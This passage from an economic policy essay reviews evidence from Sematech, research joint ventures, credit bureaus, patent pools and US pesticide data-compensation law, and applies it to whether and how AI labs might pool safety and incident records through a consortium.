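The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review of the evidence, calls the effect on members' spending small and only marginally significant. That seems harsh, because the main estimates are between 2.7 and 3.8 times their standard errors, and the usual threshold for significance is 2. Better reasons for caution are that only 32 of the observations come from members after Sematech opened, and that companies chose whether to join. The method also compares members only with non-members, whose spending Sematech may have changed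 too. The estimates for productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

AI labs could save money in the same way by sharing tests instead of each writing its own. But less duplication is not always good for safety. If a flaw takes two reports to recognise, a consortium that led its members to test less could miss more such flaws.

Irwin and Klenow also point out that this kind of sharing needs a minimum contribution. Members were free to do their own research, so without compulsory dues each would have paid almost nothing and relied on what the others paid for. The Frontier Model Forum charges its members fees but sets no minimum for the data they share.

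### Do firms of similar size join together more often?

Sematech is a single case with an unusually large subsidy. Two statistical studies of which pairs of firms form ventures appear to reach opposite conclusions about size.

Röller and colleagues studied ventures registered under the US National Cooperative Research Act. In their statistical model, the decision to form a venture depends on what the firms expect to gain. The results supported their argument that differences in size discourage firms from cooperating, while cost sharing encourages them to.

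Barba Navaretti and colleagues studied Eureka, a European programme that gives promising research projects a quality label to help them attract private money. They had company accounts for 148 pairs of partners among 85 firms. They compared these pairs with 500 chosen at random from the 3,422 other pairs these firms could have formed, and estimated how the chance of a partnership depends on the smaller firm's sales as a share of the larger firm's.

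The table applies those estimates to a pair of firms that would have a 4% chance of becoming partners if their sizes were ideally matched. About 4% of all possible pairs did become partners.

| Smaller firm's sales as a share of the larger's | Chance of a partnership |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.7% |
| 25% | 3.5% |
| 42% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 0.7% |

Partnerships were most likely when the smaller firm had about 42% of the larger one's sales, and least likely between equals. The result for equals is uncertain because the smaller firm in a typical pair had only a quarter of the larger one's sales, so few pairs can have been close to equal. The pattern was not statistically significant when the study measured size by number of employees. On average, the smaller firm had 25.3% of the larger one's sales in pairs that formed partnerships, hardly more than the 24.9% in pairs that did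 not.

The two studies disagree mainly about firms of nearly equal size. Below 42%, where most of the Eureka pairs were, more similar firms were more likely to become partners, as Röller and colleagues would expect. A test for only an overall trend might have found the same pattern in the Eureka data.

Barba Navaretti and colleagues attribute the difference to theory, since only their model lets the partners close a duplicate laboratory, which favours unequal pairs. They had no data on whether any partners closed one. The samples also differ. Eureka projects were applied research close to the market, while the American ventures were often broad consortia with little commitment from each member. *The Dynamics of Research Joint Ventures* (Duso, Pennings and Seldeslachts, 2007) reports that Röller and colleagues also lost about 70% of their observations when they matched the ventures' participants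 with company accounts.

The clearest result from Eureka is that about 35% of the pairs of firms that partnered were in the same narrowly defined industry, compared with 5% of the pairs that did not. Competition alone evidently doesn't stop firms from working together, which is encouraging for AI labs.

Neither study provides much evidence about paying a reluctant lab. They measure size by sales or staff, but a lab with modest revenue may hold more useful incident records than a much larger one. They also have no data on payments between partners, so pairs that formed only because one firm compensated the other can't be identified. Every firm in the Eureka comparison had joined at least one project, so the results describe firms choosing among partners rather than firms that refuse them all.

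### Entry and exit in American ventures

Duso and colleagues followed American ventures after they formed. Their sample contains every venture registered under the US law between 1985 and 1999 that later gained or lost a member. The number grew from 17 in 1986 to 237 in 1999. Half had about 13 firms or fewer, but a few very large ones raised the average to around 50. On average, almost four firms joined each venture per year and 1.6 left.

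New firms joined at a lower rate as a venture grew to about 121 members, and at a higher rate beyond that. Larger ventures also lost a higher proportion of their members. From these two patterns, Duso and colleagues calculated that arrivals and departures balance at just over nine firms.

That figure is an average over many industries, few of which have as few leading companies as AI does. The sample also leaves out ventures whose membership never changed, which usually had two or three firms. The figure therefore may not mean that the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members, has room for about three more.

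Some of the other results bear more directly on unequal members:

- Fewer firms joined ventures in industries where companies differed more in size. This agrees with Röller and colleagues, although it compares whole industries and not a newcomer with the existing members.
- More firms joined in concentrated industries, perhaps because a few large companies can more easily tell who is failing to contribute.
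- Members left less often if they also belonged to other ventures. Duso and colleagues suggest that a firm that free-rides in one venture risks punishment in another.

The result on membership in other ventures is relevant to the planned AI standards body, because a lab that belonged to both that body and the Forum would have more to lose from a reputation for withholding records.

Membership fees in these American consortia ranged from $2,000 to $25 million a year, and some kept the initial fee very low to encourage companies to join. If older members made up the difference, they were mildly subsidising new members' entry. This lowered the price of joining but did not compensate a firm for what it gave away.

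### Lenders that share borrowers' records

Research ventures create something new, whereas a safety consortium would mostly collect records its members already have. Credit bureaus also collect existing records, in their case lenders' records of who pays their debts. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2022) studies the launch of an American bureau for loans and leases to businesses. A lender that wanted to see other lenders' files had to contribute its own.

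A lender with many good customers had the most to contribute and the most to fear, because its files would show competitors whom to approach. Liberti and colleagues found that lenders weighed this risk against the chance to enter new markets. Lenders that stayed out at first lost borrowers to competitors that had joined, which eventually led them to join too. The inducement was access to other lenders' files, so lenders did not need to pay each other to join.

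This is what we should expect when a venture harms outsiders, since its members can wait for them to join. An AI lab outside a safety consortium would feel much less pressure to join, because its rivals can't use a collection of jailbreaks to find its best customers. The pressure would grow if large customers or insurers began to require membership, as in the nuclear industry.

A lab risks less by joining a safety consortium than a lender does by joining a credit bureau, at least commercially. An incident record with the customer's name removed is of little use to a rival's sales team. But the bureau could check contributions more easily than a safety consortium could, because a loan leaves a contract and a series of payments.

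### Patent pools and the problem of counting

In a patent pool, companies license their patents together, usually so that manufacturers can get all the patents they need for a technical standard in one contract. The manufacturers pay royalties to the pool, which divides them among the companies that contributed patents. A company with valuable patents can ask for a larger share.

Layne-Farrar and Lerner (2011), in *To Join or Not to Join*, compared companies that joined one of nine modern patent pools with companies that held relevant patents but stayed out. Companies that also made products using the standard were more likely to join. They benefit from both royalties and access to the other members' patents.

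Many patent pools divide royalties according to how many patents each member contributes. Layne-Farrar and Lerner found that companies accepted this rule more readily when their contributions were similar, and that fewer companies took part in pools that used it.

Suppose a pool of ten patents earns 100, of which one patent contributes 55 and the others 5 each. If the pool divides its income equally among the patents, the holder of the important patent gets only 10 for it, so it may prefer to license that patent separately. A safety consortium that paid the same amount for every record would put off a lab with one exceptional record for the same reason.

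AI labs have a weaker bargaining position, though, than patent holders, who can sue companies that use their patents without paying. Nobody has to buy a lab's incident records, and another lab may soon discover the same flaws. A lab that refuses to join therefore gives up the consortium's data without gaining much of a market for its own.

### Safety studies under US pesticide law

American pesticide law comes closest to a system of payment for safety data. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must show the Environmental Protection Agency studies of its effects on people and the environment. These are expensive, and repeating them for every similar product would waste money and laboratory animals. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act therefore lets a later applicant rely on an earlier company's studies, in stages:

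1. For ten years after the agency first registers a new active ingredient, competitors need the original company's permission to rely on its studies.
2. After that, and until 15 years after the company submitted a study, a competitor can rely on it without permission but must offer to pay.
3. If the two companies can't agree on a sum within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration.
4. An original company that refuses to take part in the arbitration loses its right to compensation. An applicant that refuses can lose its registration.

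The newcomer usually pays the established company, as the joint venture models predict for a firm with little to contribute. But the direction of payment depends on who holds the data, not on who arrived first. By the same principle, if an AI lab outside a consortium held studies that the members needed, the members would pay the lab.

The Act has no formula for the price, and companies have fought over whether it should reflect what the studies cost or what they are worth to the competitor. In one early case, arbitrators awarded Stauffer Chemical half its testing costs and a royalty on its rival's sales. An AI consortium would face the same argument, because a record of a serious failure may cost almost nothing to copy and still be worth a great deal to a lab about to make the same mistake.

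Arbitration could give a lab less to gain by exaggerating its reluctance, because an outsider would set the payment after hearing both sides in private. It works for pesticides because neither company has a better alternative under the law. The company that produced the studies has already given them to the government, and the competitor can't sell its product without them. An AI lab usually hasn't given its records to anyone, and its rivals can sell their models without seeing them, so the lab could decline arbitration and lose only the payment.
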